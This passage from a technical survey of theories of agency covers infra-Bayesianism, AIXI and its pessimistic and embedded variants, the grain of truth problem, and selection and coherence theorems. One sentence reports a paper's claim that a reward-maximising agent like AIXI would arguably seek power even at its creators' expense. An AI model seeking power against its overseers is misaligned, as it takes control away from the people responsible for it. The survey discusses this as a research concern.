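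Kosoy has also sketched a more direct link to modal UDT, a version of updateless decision theory that does have a definition. In modal UDT, the agent looks for the action from which it can prove the best result. Kosoy takes any one-off decision and adds a perfect predictor about which the agent knows nothing. Under the maximin rule, the agent then picks the action a for which its belief, combined with "the predictor will predict a", implies the highest reward. This is modal UDT's rule, with implication between beliefs in place of proof. She has checked this only for credal sets, not for infradistributions in general.

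### Copies and the anthropic trilemma

Yudkowsky's anthropic trilemma is about how to assign probabilities when minds can be copied. Suppose a man buys a lottery ticket with a one in a hundred million chance of winning, and arranges for a computer to run a trillion copies of him for a few seconds if he wins. On average, ten thousand copies see a winning ticket for every one that sees a losing ticket. It seems absurd that he could make himself expect to win by doing this, but it is hard to say what is wrong with counting the copies.

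Kosoy replaces the man with a population of robots that learn by reinforcement. In a version of her example, each robot enters a red or a blue room with equal probability and then presses one of two buttons. Button A copies every robot in a red room, and button B copies every robot in a blue one. Two-thirds of the robots will remember a red room if they all press A, but only one-third will if they all press B. The probability of having seen red therefore seems to depend on what the robots did afterwards. No ordinary model of an environment allows this, but it resembles a game with a predictor, where what the agent sees can depend on what it will do.

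Kosoy's proposed hypothesis uses the same trick used for Newcomb's problem. An imaginary adversary picks a moment and guesses the robots' policy up to then. The hypothesis simulates the population, picks one robot at random and replays what that robot saw. The agent gets the maximum reward if its action differs from the guess, and also once the chosen moment has passed. Kosoy argues that a typical robot will eventually learn this hypothesis and earn about as much as the hypothesis guarantees, for any fixed way of counting copies.

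This sketch has gaps. It assumes the robots can learn the hypothesis. Kosoy thinks the guarantee equals the best average reward any policy could achieve, but says this would need checking. Her worked model includes copying but no erasing of memories. Even if all the steps hold, the result is about how well a population of robots will do. The man with the lottery ticket wanted to know what to expect, so he may feel that this doesn't answer his question.

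### An agent without a special viewpoint

Kosoy and Appel developed infra-Bayesian physicalism for agents that are part of the world they reason about. Kosoy explained to Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* that an agent such as AIXI has to state every hypothesis in terms of its own actions and observations, so the laws of physics alone aren't a hypothesis for it. It also needs bridge rules, which translate particles and fields into what its camera will show, and these rules are extremely complicated.

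This can lead an agent to strange conclusions. If somebody throws a towel over its camera and every pixel turns black, the agent takes seriously the idea that a constant of nature changes whenever that camera goes dark. A physicist would find this idea very contrived, but "all the pixels are black" is a very short description in the agent's terms, so the idea is only slightly more complex than ordinary physics. Such an agent also can't make sense of evolution or cosmology as explanations of why it exists, because its hypotheses contain nothing from before its first observation.

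A physicalist agent's hypotheses describe the universe from outside, with no special place for the agent. The agent knows its own source code and searches the described universe for places where that code is running. If the hypothesis is true, the agent should expect to see the inputs the code receives there. If the code isn't running anywhere, the agent can more or less ignore that universe. In effect, one general rule for what counts as running a program replaces the separate bridge rules that each hypothesis would otherwise need.

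The original theory also restricts what such an agent can want. Under its monotonicity principle, an agent can never prefer that a computation not run, other things being equal. It may prefer a happy simulated life to a miserable one, but it can't prefer an idle computer to the miserable one. Critics consider this a serious problem, since many people believe that some lives are worse than no life at all. A defender can reply that computing power is limited, so an agent that values happy lives more will still replace miserable ones with them. But if the only alternative to a miserable simulation is to run nothing, the agent still has no reason to stop it.

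Physicalism also changes the results in problems with predictors. Kosoy says that a physicalist agent would take one box in a straightforward repeated version of the transparent game that the other agent fails. In another problem, an agent presses one of two buttons and then plays Newcomb's problem, and Omega fills the closed box only if the agent would take one box whichever button it pressed. Updateless decision theory recommends taking one box, but a physicalist agent might take both, because it doesn't regard the agent that pressed the other button as itself and so considers that agent's choice unpredictable.

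Filan asked whether physicalism would help with games in which players can read each other's source code. Kosoy thought it probably wasn't needed there and that infra-Bayesianism alone might be enough, though she didn't yet have a good solution. She expected to need physicalism for stranger cases, such as bargaining between agents in different universes.

### The premise of a simple theory

All these extensions rest on a premise that Kosoy has stated in discussion: "There is a simple mathematical theory of agency". She compares it to the simple theories of probability and computational complexity. She bases her best guess at the theory's outline on its simplicity, how natural its requirements seem, and whether she can prove interesting theorems with it. She concedes that this explanation isn't very legible and that writing a clear one would be a project in itself.

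One reader asked what evidence made this particular theory worth considering. Another doubted that anyone could complete a theory of agents, especially soon, and thought that theorems about worlds without irreversible mistakes have little to do with making agents built on language models safe. Kosoy replied that by "complete" she meant only that the theory would exist and engineers could use it, as with information theory, and that "create" would have been a better word. She also doesn't regard making language-model agents safer as a viable route to aligned AI.

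The premise affects how much weight to give elegance. Appel has written that the unlimited reward in Newcomb's problem began as a "weird hack that happens to work" and later followed from the most elegant version of the mathematics. Someone who already expects a simple theory can count this as evidence for infra-Bayesianism, but for anyone else it shows only that the mathematics suits games with predictors.

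### Active inference and selection theorems

Nobody seems to have published a map between infra-Bayesianism and active inference in either direction. Both have expected utility maximisation as a special or limiting case, but that doesn't mean either contains the other.

The most obvious map from active inference to infra-Bayesianism, which gives each cheese a utility, fails. The active inference mouse with weak preferences chose an even chance of Brie or Camembert over certain cheddar, although it liked cheddar best. An infra-Bayesian mouse that knows the probabilities values that gamble at the average of its utilities for Brie and Camembert. If it also likes cheddar best, this average can't be more than its utility for cheddar, so it won't prefer the gamble. A working map would have to change what counts as an outcome, or let rewards depend on beliefs or probabilities.

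*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists a descriptive theory of agents among its key problems. Such a theory would identify which systems are agents, and Kosoy wants to use it to study how evolution or training can produce agents by accident. She names Wentworth's selection theorems programme as related here, but doesn't derive it from infra-Bayesianism. An infra-Bayesian regret bound shows that agents of a certain kind will do well, while a selection theorem would need something closer to the converse, that agents which do well will be of that kind.

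Kosoy has described an unpublished theorem that, under mild assumptions, a designer can express virtually any guarantee as an infra-Bayesian problem whose solution achieves the strongest possible version of that guarantee. She has also asked which decision rules allow an agent to learn natural classes of hypotheses. Maximin does, as do some close relatives and some rules that in effect assume nature will cooperate. If no other rules do, the need to learn would be a reason to expect something like maximin, but Kosoy lists whether any others do as an open problem.

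## AIXI as a common starting point

Supporters of active inference and infra-Bayesianism say their theories cover many kinds of agent. AIXI is a single agent that Hutter designed to handle every kind of task. Its definition combines Bayesian learning, expected reward and planning, and theorists can change one at a time and see what happens to the others.

### Every program a hypothesis

At each step AIXI takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r. Its hypotheses about the environment are programs. A program ν gives a probability for each possible percept, given the history so far, h, and the latest action. AIXI considers all such programs and gives each a prior weight of

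w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)),

where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest description of ν. It updates these weights by Bayes' rule and predicts with the weighted average, called the universal mixture:

ξ(e | h, a) = Σ_ν w(ν | h) ν(e | h, a).

Suppose a mouse considers only two programs. A 12-bit program puts cheese on the left every day, and a 10-bit program tosses a fair coin to choose the side. The coin program starts with four times the weight of the 12-bit program. After five days of cheese on the left, the coin program's relative weight has fallen by a factor of 32, so the 12-bit program is now eight times as probable. The mouse now assigns a probability of about 0.94 to cheese on the left tomorrow.

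AIXI plans with the same mixture. The value of an action is

Q(h, a) = Σ_e ξ(e | h, a) [r + γ max_a′ Q(hae, a′)],

and AIXI takes the action with the highest value. The maximum inside the brackets means that it plans to use whatever it will have observed by then. This is the Bayes-optimal planning that Wei compares with active inference, applied to every computable environment at once.

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter calls a model universal if it doesn't depend on the true environment and can solve any solvable problem and learn any learnable task. AIXI's hypotheses include every MDP or POMDP with computable probabilities, and also environments such as a game whose rules change every week. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) restates the theorem that supports the claim about learning. If the true environment μ is among the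 hypotheses, the KL divergence of the true probabilities from the predicted ones, summed over all time, is on average at most K(μ) bits, where K(μ) is the length of the shortest description of μ. If that description is 1,000 bits long, AIXI's total prediction error is therefore at most 1,000 bits on average, however long it runs.

The theorem covers predictions along the path that AIXI takes. Hutter is more cautious about actions, writing only that there is hope that AIXI's choices will converge to those of an agent that knows the true environment.

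Other agents also aren't special cases of AIXI just because AIXI covers their tasks. AIXI's environments include computable bandit problems, but Kosoy's bandit algorithm isn't a version of AIXI, and its regret bound doesn't carry over to AIXI.

In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter used the same weights to define a measure of intelligence. An agent's score is the expected reward of its policy π in each environment, V_ν(π), averaged over all computable environments:

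Υ(π) = Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) V_ν(π).

AIXI gets the highest possible score almost by definition, because it is the agent that maximises this sum. The score is informative about other agents only as far as one accepts the weights.

### Computation and the choice of prior

A program can approximate the universal mixture from below by running more and more hypotheses for longer and longer, although nobody can tell how close the approximation is. AIXI's actions are harder to compute. Meulemans and colleagues note that no program can produce a series of guesses that always settles on AIXI's next action, even with unlimited time. Such a program exists for an agent whose actions are within a small margin of the best, but its user can't know when the guesses have settled.

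The prior causes a different problem, because K(ν) depends on the programming language used to write the descriptions. Changing the language changes each length by at most a fixed number of bits, so for prediction the choice matters less and less as evidence comes in, but an agent that chooses actions may never collect that evidence.

Suppose a mouse gets crumbs worth 0.6 a day on a shelf. It believes that if it leaves, it will never eat again with probability p, and will otherwise find cheese worth 1 a day. It stays if p is above 0.4. Someone can choose a programming language in which the program for the world where leaving is disastrous is very short, which pushes p above 0.4 at the start. The mouse then stays on the shelf forever and predicts the crumbs perfectly, so the theorem about prediction error still holds.

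Building on earlier work by Jan Leike and Hutter, Meulemans and colleagues prove for their own version of the agent that for any deterministic policy and environment, some beliefs make that policy optimal. They call such beliefs dogmatic. The prior can therefore have the same effect as the reward function R_π, which gives a point for following the policy π. AIXI's definition rules out a policy only after someone has fixed the language that determines the prior.

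### Rewards and histories that stop

AIXI receives its rewards as part of its percepts. The farmer could only send it a number when she saw barley in the barn, and it would try to maximize those numbers rather than the barley. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) says that this arguably leads AIXI to seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they choose. The paper replaces the sum of rewards with a utility function over whole histories of actions and percepts.

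Some utility functions have no optimal policy. Suppose an agent that doesn't mind waiting gets a single reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the step at which it first presses a button. Pressing one step later is always better, but never pressing earns nothing, so no policy is optimal. Wyeth and Hutter ensure that an optimal policy exists by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which roughly means that what happens very late can make only a small difference to the utility. The utility still depends only on what the agent does and perceives, so the farmer's barley counts only as it appears to the agent. Infra-Bayesian physicalism is an attempt to remove that restriction.

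A utility function over endless histories raises a question that the sum of rewards had concealed. Some of AIXI's programs print a few percepts and then stop, or run forever without printing another. No algorithm can identify all of them, so they have to stay in the mixture. Their probabilities form a semimeasure, in which the probabilities of the possible continuations of a history x can add up to less than the probability of x itself:

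ν(x) ≥ Σ_a ν(xa).

Suppose a program prints 0 with probability 1/4, prints 1 with probability 1/4 and otherwise prints nothing, so half of the probability is missing. Researchers have usually treated the missing half as the chance that the history ends, or that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for this and propose treating the missing half as ignorance. Each symbol then has a probability of at least 1/4, so the probability of 0 could be anything from 1/4 to 3/4, and the belief is a set of probability distributions, called a credal set.

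Suppose that 0 is worth 8 to the agent and 1 is worth 2. If the missing half of the probability represents ignorance and the agent assumes the worst, that half all goes to 1, and the value is 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 2 = 3.5. If it represents the chance that the history ends, someone must also choose the worth d of an ended history, and the value is 0.25 × 8 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.5d = 2.5 + 0.5d.

The two values are equal when d is 2, the utility of the worse continuation. More generally, for utilities that are never negative, assuming the worst about the missing probability gives the same value as assuming that the history ends and assigning that ending the utility of its worst possible continuation. Every pessimistic value function can therefore be converted explicitly, and without loss, into an ordinary expected utility. The converse fails because an agent that treats the missing probability as death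 may assign death any utility. If the agent values an early end at 0 or at 10, no worst case over the two symbols will reproduce its evaluation.

AIXI's usual value function is the sum of discounted rewards received before the history ends. It fits both readings if no reward is negative and zero is a possible reward, because the worst continuation is then an endless run of zero rewards, which adds nothing to the sum, just like death.

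Without these conditions, the readings can recommend different actions. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, an agent can choose action 1 for a reward of 1 or action 2 for a reward of 2, but half of the probability goes missing whenever it chooses action 2. The reward at step t counts for 2^(−t). On the pessimistic reading, each missing reward counts as 1, the lowest there is:

| Policy | Value if the history ends | Value under ignorance |
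|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always action 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

The agent that fears death takes action 1, and the agent that assumes the worst about what it doesn't know takes action 2. The second agent assumes only the worst percept on the list, which is better than dying. Negative rewards reverse the comparison. As Martin, Everitt and Hutter pointed out in 2016, an agent that gets −1 or −2 at every step would prefer to die. If it instead assumes the worst about what it doesn't know, it expects −2 forever.

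The pessimistic reading has a technical advantage. If a program can approximate the utility function from below, a program can also approximate the value from below. This isn't true in general of values that include death. Wyeth and Hutter add that the existing approximations of AIXI don't need this property. They also say that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism, and suggest looking for a principled way to distribute the missing probability.

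### How close this comes to infra-Bayesianism

Like infra-Bayesianism, the pessimistic version of AIXI uses the maximin rule over credal sets. The value of the whole mixture is the weighted sum of the values of the separate programs, each computed with its own worst case. Kosoy's formula for an agent with many hypotheses also has this form.

But the credal sets are of a very restricted kind, because a program that stops predicting places no constraint on any later bit. A semimeasure therefore can't express Kosoy's hypothesis that the even bits are zero and the odd ones may be anything. If it leaves the first bit unconstrained, it has no probability left to assign to the second, so its credal set includes sequences in which the second bit is one.

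The restriction also makes updating easier. The pessimistic agent is equivalent to an expected utility maximiser with fixed values for ended histories, so it can keep to its plans without the correction that the bettor on Ellsberg's urn needed.

Wyeth and Hutter thank Kosoy for discussions and cite her work with Appel, but don't state a map between the theories, and they call their own analysis "exploratory and not very deep". They prove no regret bounds. Kosoy and Appel's bounds don't apply here, because they require limited classes of hypotheses, and AIXI's class includes environments where a first mistake can't be undone. The infra-Bayesian decision rule therefore covers this version of AIXI, but the learning theory doesn't.

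### The grain of truth problem

AIXI's class of environments excludes any environment that contains another AIXI, a case that matters a great deal in practice. AIXI is uncomputable, so no program on its list describes such an environment, and the theorem about prediction error does not apply.

A larger list doesn't easily solve this. Suppose two Bayesian players each have a list of policies the other might follow. Player 1 works out her best policy, which isn't on player 2's list, so he adds it. This changes his predictions and therefore his own best policy, which may now be missing from her list. She adds it, her best policy changes, and so on. *Embedded Agency* describes the grain of truth problem as finding a prior that lets players give some positive probability to each other's true behaviour. The problem is worth solving because, as the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in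 1993, Bayesian players with a grain of truth in repeated games end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's policy is the best reply to the others' policies.

The solution uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that programs can query. It answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?", where M may query the same oracle. When the probability is exactly p, the oracle answers at random. This avoids a contradiction when a program queries whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle gives each answer with probability 1/2, the program outputs 1 with probability 1/2, so either answer is acceptable.

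Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used such oracles in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). Their result, as stated in Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), is that the best policy for a Bayesian agent over the class of programs with access to the oracle is itself computable with the oracle. An environment that contains other such agents is therefore also in the class. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) covers games whose rules the players don't know and constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

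Some reflective oracles are no harder to compute than the approximate version of AIXI. The larger drawback is the need for a shared oracle, which Meulemans and colleagues describe as a kind of "precomputed consistency".

### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues also remove the separation between the agent and its environment. Their agent's hypotheses are programs, called universes, that produce both its actions and its percepts. When the agent considers an action, it updates its beliefs as if it had learned that it takes that action. Its choice can therefore be evidence about what others will do, as in evidential decision theory.

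They illustrate this with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. A player who defects alone gets 3, and the other gets nothing. Suppose two identical agents play repeatedly and care only about the current round. Each assigns a prior probability of 0.1 to the other being its copy, and otherwise expects an independent player drawn from the same prior over policies. Suppose also that a policy drawn from this prior defects in all of the first k rounds with probability 2^(−k), at least for small k.

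Matching moves are more likely between copies. After k rounds of mutual defection, the probability of a copy is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2^(−k)).

With these payoffs, cooperating has the higher expected reward once this probability passes 1/2. The probability is 0.47 after three rounds and 0.64 after four, so both agents defect in the first four rounds and cooperate from then on. If the prior gives too little weight to copies compared with policies that always defect, the agents never start to cooperate.

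Mutual cooperation in a single round isn't a Nash equilibrium, because that concept considers a change in one player's policy while holding the other's fixed. Meulemans and colleagues replace it with the subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent's policy must be best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its action relates to the others' actions, and those beliefs must assign the right probabilities to what actually happens. They prove that in repeated games their agents come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium if the agents have a grain of truth and rule out no history in advance. When players have private observations, the agents approach a version of the equilibrium that allows for correlations between what they have seen.

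Universal agents that share a reflective oracle provably have a grain of truth, so the result applies to them. The guarantee is limited, because beliefs about actions that nobody takes can stay wrong forever, as they did for the mouse on the shelf.

A second oracle, the reflective universal inductor, answers questions about the mixture over universes. If a program may never answer, a reflective oracle assigns the missing probability to 0 or 1 arbitrarily, while the reflective universal inductor leaves it out. With the new oracle, however, all agents must have the same prior and can plan only a limited, though growing, number of steps ahead.

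The theory contains ordinary Bayesian agents exactly, since an agent whose prior treats its own policy and its environment as independent acts just like a Bayes-optimal agent that considers only environments. Conversely, an ordinary agent given an embedded agent's predictions as its only hypothesis will behave identically to the embedded agent. Meulemans and colleagues call this trivial, because the ordinary agent is then certain of its environment while the embedded one is still uncertain. The construction reproduces the agent's actions but not its beliefs, as does the least favourable prior for infra-Bayesian agents.

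The exact special case doesn't include their universal agent. They prove that a prior favouring short programs never treats policies and environments as independent, whatever the programming language, because a universe whose parts share code has a shorter description.

### Empowerment and active inference

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, say that AIXI's criterion for choosing actions is mathematically equivalent to minimising expected free energy, as in active inference. They say that AIXI also maximises empowerment, which measures how much information an agent's actions can carry about what happens next. An agent has high empowerment when it can choose among many distinguishable futures.

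Hayashi and Takahashi base their argument on Self-AIXI, an agent that Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023. Self-AIXI predicts its own future actions and improves on them one step at a time, whereas AIXI would plan indefinitely. Hayashi and Takahashi turn action values into probabilities proportional to exp(Q). This leaves the best action the same, but it can be done for any agent that has action values. They then add a penalty for the KL divergence between the optimal policy and the agent's prediction of its own policy. They acknowledge that the original Self-AIXI has no such penalty.

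The link to active inference is an approximate equation in which a similar divergence is part of a free energy. An active inference agent's goals enter through a distribution of preferred outcomes, which this free energy lacks. Here goals enter only through the optimal policy, which the agent is still trying to find.

The step to empowerment also has a gap. Hayashi and Takahashi write variational empowerment as the information that actions carry about the future minus the divergence, and argue that the agent maximises it as the divergence goes to zero. But reducing the divergence to zero only makes the approximation exact, without increasing the information. Suppose a mouse can live in a cage with a single lever and a reward of 1 a day, or in a meadow with a hundred paths and a reward of 0.9 a day. If AIXI knows this, it picks the cage for the higher reward, even though its actions there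 carry less information about the future.

They also assert without proof that the divergence goes to zero, and rely on Self-AIXI becoming as good as AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues later proved that this can fail. For a suitable programming language and a computable environment, an agent that looks a fixed number of steps ahead, as Self-AIXI does, never converges to the policy that is best according to its own beliefs, even though it has a grain of truth.

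The connection is therefore only a resemblance between formulas. Da Costa and colleagues' theorem about reward maximisation is a better model for a real connection, but it would have to cover unknown environments, an endless history and infinitely many programs to apply to AIXI.

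## Selection theorems as a common heading for results about agents

John Wentworth's selection theorems programme asks what agents will have in common if some process selects them for success, whereas Hutter defined an agent and then asked how well it would do. In *Selection Theorems* (2021), Wentworth gathers existing results that answer parts of this question and suggests how to find more. For example, he notes that organisms which stay in one place don't usually develop brains, and asks whether this could become a general theorem about agents.

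A full answer would give the agent's type signature, which includes its components (perhaps a utility function and a probability distribution), what passes between them and the environment, and how they correspond to the neurons or circuits that make up the agent. A selection theorem usually assumes part of the type signature and derives another part.

To predict what a real selection process will produce, a theorist needs both a proof that every agent that performs well enough has a certain structure and a reason to think the process finds agents that perform that well. Wentworth's definition of a selection theorem requires only the proof, and he states many of his examples without any selection process.

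### Bets, wealth and committees

Suppose a mouse prefers Brie to cheddar, cheddar to Camembert and Camembert to Brie, and will give up a crumb to swap its cheese for one it prefers. After three such swaps, it can end up with its original cheese and three fewer crumbs. The mouse has then followed a dominated strategy, meaning another available strategy was better in some way the mouse cares about and worse in none.

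Wentworth reads coherence theorems as generalising this argument to show that any undominated strategy is equivalent to maximising expected utility. The theorems assume that the environment offers the agent well-defined bets. They usually also assume that the agent has something like money to bet with and that its preferences don't depend on its internal state. They don't specify what the agent wants, or whether anything inside it corresponds to a utility function.

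The Kelly criterion is about agents that bet repeatedly and can stake any share of their wealth each time. Suppose each bet pays even odds and wins with probability 0.6. If an agent always stakes a share f, its wealth grows at an average rate of

g(f) = 0.6 log(1 + f) + 0.4 log(1 − f),

which is highest when f is 0.2. An agent that maximises expected money stakes everything, because that gives the highest average. Starting from $1, the results after 100 bets are:

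| Share staked | Average wealth | Wealth after 60 wins and 40 losses |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $50 | $7.49 |
| 50% | about $13,800 | $0.03 |
| 100% | about $83 million | $0 |

The huge average in the last row comes from the tiny chance of winning 100 consecutive times. In the long run, agents that maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth have the highest growth rate with probability 1. This result is more specific than the coherence theorems, which allow any utility function. The criterion only predicts which agents will end up with the most money, and gives no reason to value the logarithm of money.

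The prediction depends on how the agents are selected. If each agent gets a new dollar every round and has to put its winnings in a safe, the agents that stake the whole dollar end up richest. The number of rounds matters too. If a million agents stake everything on separate bets, only about 6,000 of them have any money after ten rounds, but each of those has $1,024, so the group has about $6.2 million. A million Kelly bettors would have about $1.5 million. After 40 rounds, the agents that stake everything will almost certainly all be bankrupt.

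Wentworth's third kind of agent is a committee. Suppose a mouse compares hiding places by food and safety, and moves only if it gains on one score and loses on neither. The pantry scores 2 for food and 1 for safety, and the attic scores 1 for food and 2 for safety, so the mouse stays in whichever it starts in. It is not indifferent between them, because an indifferent mouse in the attic would move if a biscuit raised the pantry's food score to 2.1. This mouse would stay because the pantry is still less safe.

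No single utility function over hiding places fits these choices. The mouse acts like two subagents, one that wants food and one that wants safety, each with a veto. Wentworth had this idea after trying to apply coherence theorems to financial markets, which don't behave like a single expected utility maximiser. He argues that if an agent's choices can depend on its internal state, its undominated strategies are the Pareto-optimal ones for several utility functions, meaning that no other strategy is better by one of them and worse by none. He proved this for choices without uncertainty and conjectured a version with probabilities. The result doesn't show that the mouse's brain has two parts, although some researchers have developed a separate theory about coalitions of subagents.

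### A class of theorems

These results differ on what goals an agent will have, which may be any utility function, the logarithm of wealth, or several utility functions at once. They don't contradict one another, because they start from different premises. Depending on the premises, selection can produce an expected utility maximiser or a committee with several utility functions.

Expected utility maximisers appear in Wentworth's selection theorems programme as the conclusion of certain theorems. Nobody has to translate them into a more general kind of agent, so it would be misleading to say that the programme contains expected utility theory. A researcher in any framework could add a theorem to the programme by proving that success in some class of environments requires the kind of agent she studies.

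A review of *Selection Theorems* compares selection theorems to results in complexity theory. Any method that sorts a list by comparing two items at a time needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, because there are n! possible orders and each comparison has only two possible results. For ten items, that means at least 22 comparisons. The bound holds for every such method, but a programmer still needs a specific method to sort a list. The reviewer also thinks the programme should cover more than agents, because a language model trained only to predict text can be powerful without fitting the usual idea of an agent.

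The existing results have a common form, but nobody can deduce the Kelly criterion from the argument about committees. Wentworth thinks most of the core ideas will eventually end up in a few "Fundamental Theorems of Agency", or perhaps only one. Such a theorem could unify the results if researchers could use it to predict which kinds of agents to expect under which conditions.

### Can an agent leave its preferences incomplete?

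Coherence theorems have influenced AI safety more than the other examples. People often cite them to argue that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility, because such systems won't follow dominated strategies and, according to a theorem, only expected utility maximisers can be sure to avoid them. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that no such theorem exists.

Thornley examines the theorems that people usually cite. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit an expected utility function if and only if they satisfy the axioms of completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Dominated strategies don't appear in their theorem or in Savage's. Dutch book arguments, which are about sets of bets that lose money whatever happens, restrict an agent's probabilities but not its preferences. The complete class theorem does connect undominated policies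 with expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

Completeness means that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. Thornley imagines someone who prefers neither a Fabergé egg nor a long-lost wedding album when choosing between them. If the person were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg and the dollar to the album. If they still have no preference, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which completeness rules out. The mouse with two scores has such a gap between the pantry and the attic.

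Someone could try to exploit such a gap. Suppose the mouse is in the pantry with the biscuit, and they offer it the attic. It prefers neither place, so it might go. They then offer it the pantry again, but without the biscuit. It has no preference between the attic and the plain pantry either, so it might go back, and would then be worse off than if it had never moved.

Thornley replies that the mouse's preferences never force it to make both moves. It could stay in the attic by following the rule "Never choose anything worse than an option you have already turned down". He shows that this rule protects an agent from every trap of this kind, and never makes it act against its preferences, if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from its last choice. His objection also weakens the case for the other axioms, because the philosopher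 Johan Gustafsson's arguments that agents who violate them will lose money all assume completeness.

Defenders of coherence have a stronger case when chance is involved. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two moves the mouse can make. After heads it can gain 3 in food and lose 1 in safety, and after tails it can lose 1 in food and gain 3 in safety. The mouse gains nothing if it refuses any move that lowers a score, whereas accepting whichever move comes up gains it 1 on each score on average. Refusing both is therefore a dominated plan by the mouse's own standards, although it doesn't break Thornley's rule.

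The mouse can avoid this by choosing an undominated plan in advance and keeping to it. But if an agent can also randomise among plans, any undominated plan maximises some weighted sum of the average scores, so in that one problem the mouse acts like an expected utility maximiser. The weights may be different in the next problem, just as a Bayesian may need a different prior to imitate an infra-Bayesian agent in each problem. A defender could answer that an agent's whole life is a single problem with one set of weights. To guarantee this, the agent would need to start with a plan for every offer it might ever get, which is a strong assumption about a trained system.

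Thornley's criticism does little to weaken Kosoy's position, since Kosoy treats the theorems as evidence for expected utility and not as proof. Wentworth also thinks neither their assumptions nor their conclusion is quite right for real agents. For his programme, the useful question is whether evolution or training would remove an agent with incomplete preferences. Proving that such an agent could lose a little through certain trades isn't enough if nobody ever offers it those trades.

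### What success requires an agent to know

Some newer theorems assume nothing about an agent's preferences and only require it to succeed at tasks. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that can be given a goal, such as "Go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher". It assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, and that the agent can see every state and reach any state from any other. It also assumes that, for every goal with up to n sub-goals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

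Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can query such an agent's policy can work out the probability P of each transition, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Suppose a lever gives food with probability 0.7. An agent presses it ten times, aiming to get food either at most r times or more than r times, and its first move shows which aim it has chosen. When r is 6, "more than 6" has a probability of 0.65, so a good agent chooses it. When r is 7, "at most 7" has a probability of 0.62, so the agent switches. An observer who sees the switch can infer that the median number of successes is 7 and that the lever works about 70% of the time.

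For a transition with probability 0.5 and a δ of 0.1, the error bound is 0.075 when n is 101 and 0.0075 when n is 10,001. Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9) must have an accurate model if its goals are long enough. When n is 10,001, its error is at most about 0.022.

The guarantee is much weaker for rare transitions. If a transition has a probability of 1% and n is 101, the error can be about 1.5 percentage points, so an agent could pass the test without knowing that the transition is possible. The theorem also doesn't apply to the two environments Kosoy describes, where the first action is irreversible. If every goal concerns only the next step, the policy needn't reveal anything about the probabilities, because the agent only has to know which action is most likely to work.

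Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

Savage's theorem assigns an agent beliefs that fit its choices but may be false. The new theorem recovers the true probabilities of the environment. But it shows only that the agent's policy contains this information, not that the agent uses a model to plan or that any particular part of the agent stores one.

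Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that the agent performs well on average, and allows it to choose at random and see only part of the state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem in the same direction. Nayebi turns each prediction into a bet. If an outcome has a probability of 0.8, an agent that always bets on it wins 80% of the time. An agent that bets against it with probability w wins with probability 0.8 − 0.6w, which is lower than the best possible success rate by a fraction 0.75w. An agent that falls short by at most 3% on such bets therefore bets the wrong way at most 4% of the time.

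Nayebi also shows when an agent needs memory. Suppose a mouse sees one of two cues and then walks to a junction that looks the same whichever cue it saw. After one cue the food is on the left with probability 0.8, and after the other it is on the right with probability 0.8. If the mouse's memory is the same after either cue, it must bet the same way, so its loss averages 0.375. Any mouse that does better must remember something about the cue.

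These bets reveal only which outcome the agent thinks is more likely. An agent that gives an outcome a probability of 0.6 makes the same bets as one that gives it 0.9. To recover the probabilities, Nayebi has the agent choose between betting on the outcome and entering lotteries with known chances of winning. With ten lotteries and an average loss of 1%, the typical error is at most 0.15.

Some of his other conclusions sound stronger than the theorems behind them. He says that tests which fall into separate blocks select for modularity, but the proof only requires the agent to remember the distinctions that each block tests, which a single memory without separate modules could do. He also compares variables that track a change of circumstances to basic functions of emotion, but the theorem only requires that the memory differ whenever the change reverses a confident bet.

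His convergence result comes closer to a type signature. If two agents have almost no regret on the same tests, and neither remembers more than the tests require, then their memories must divide the possible histories into the same groups, though the labels may differ. The tests alone determine what the agents must remember, since no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must keep a distinction that never affects its success.

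### Training as the selection process

These theorems describe agents that already succeed, but do not establish whether training will produce them. Training often involves selection. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes training loops that run many copies of a model, keep those whose actions earn rewards and drop the rest. Customers similarly select among copies when they give the next job to the one that completed the last.

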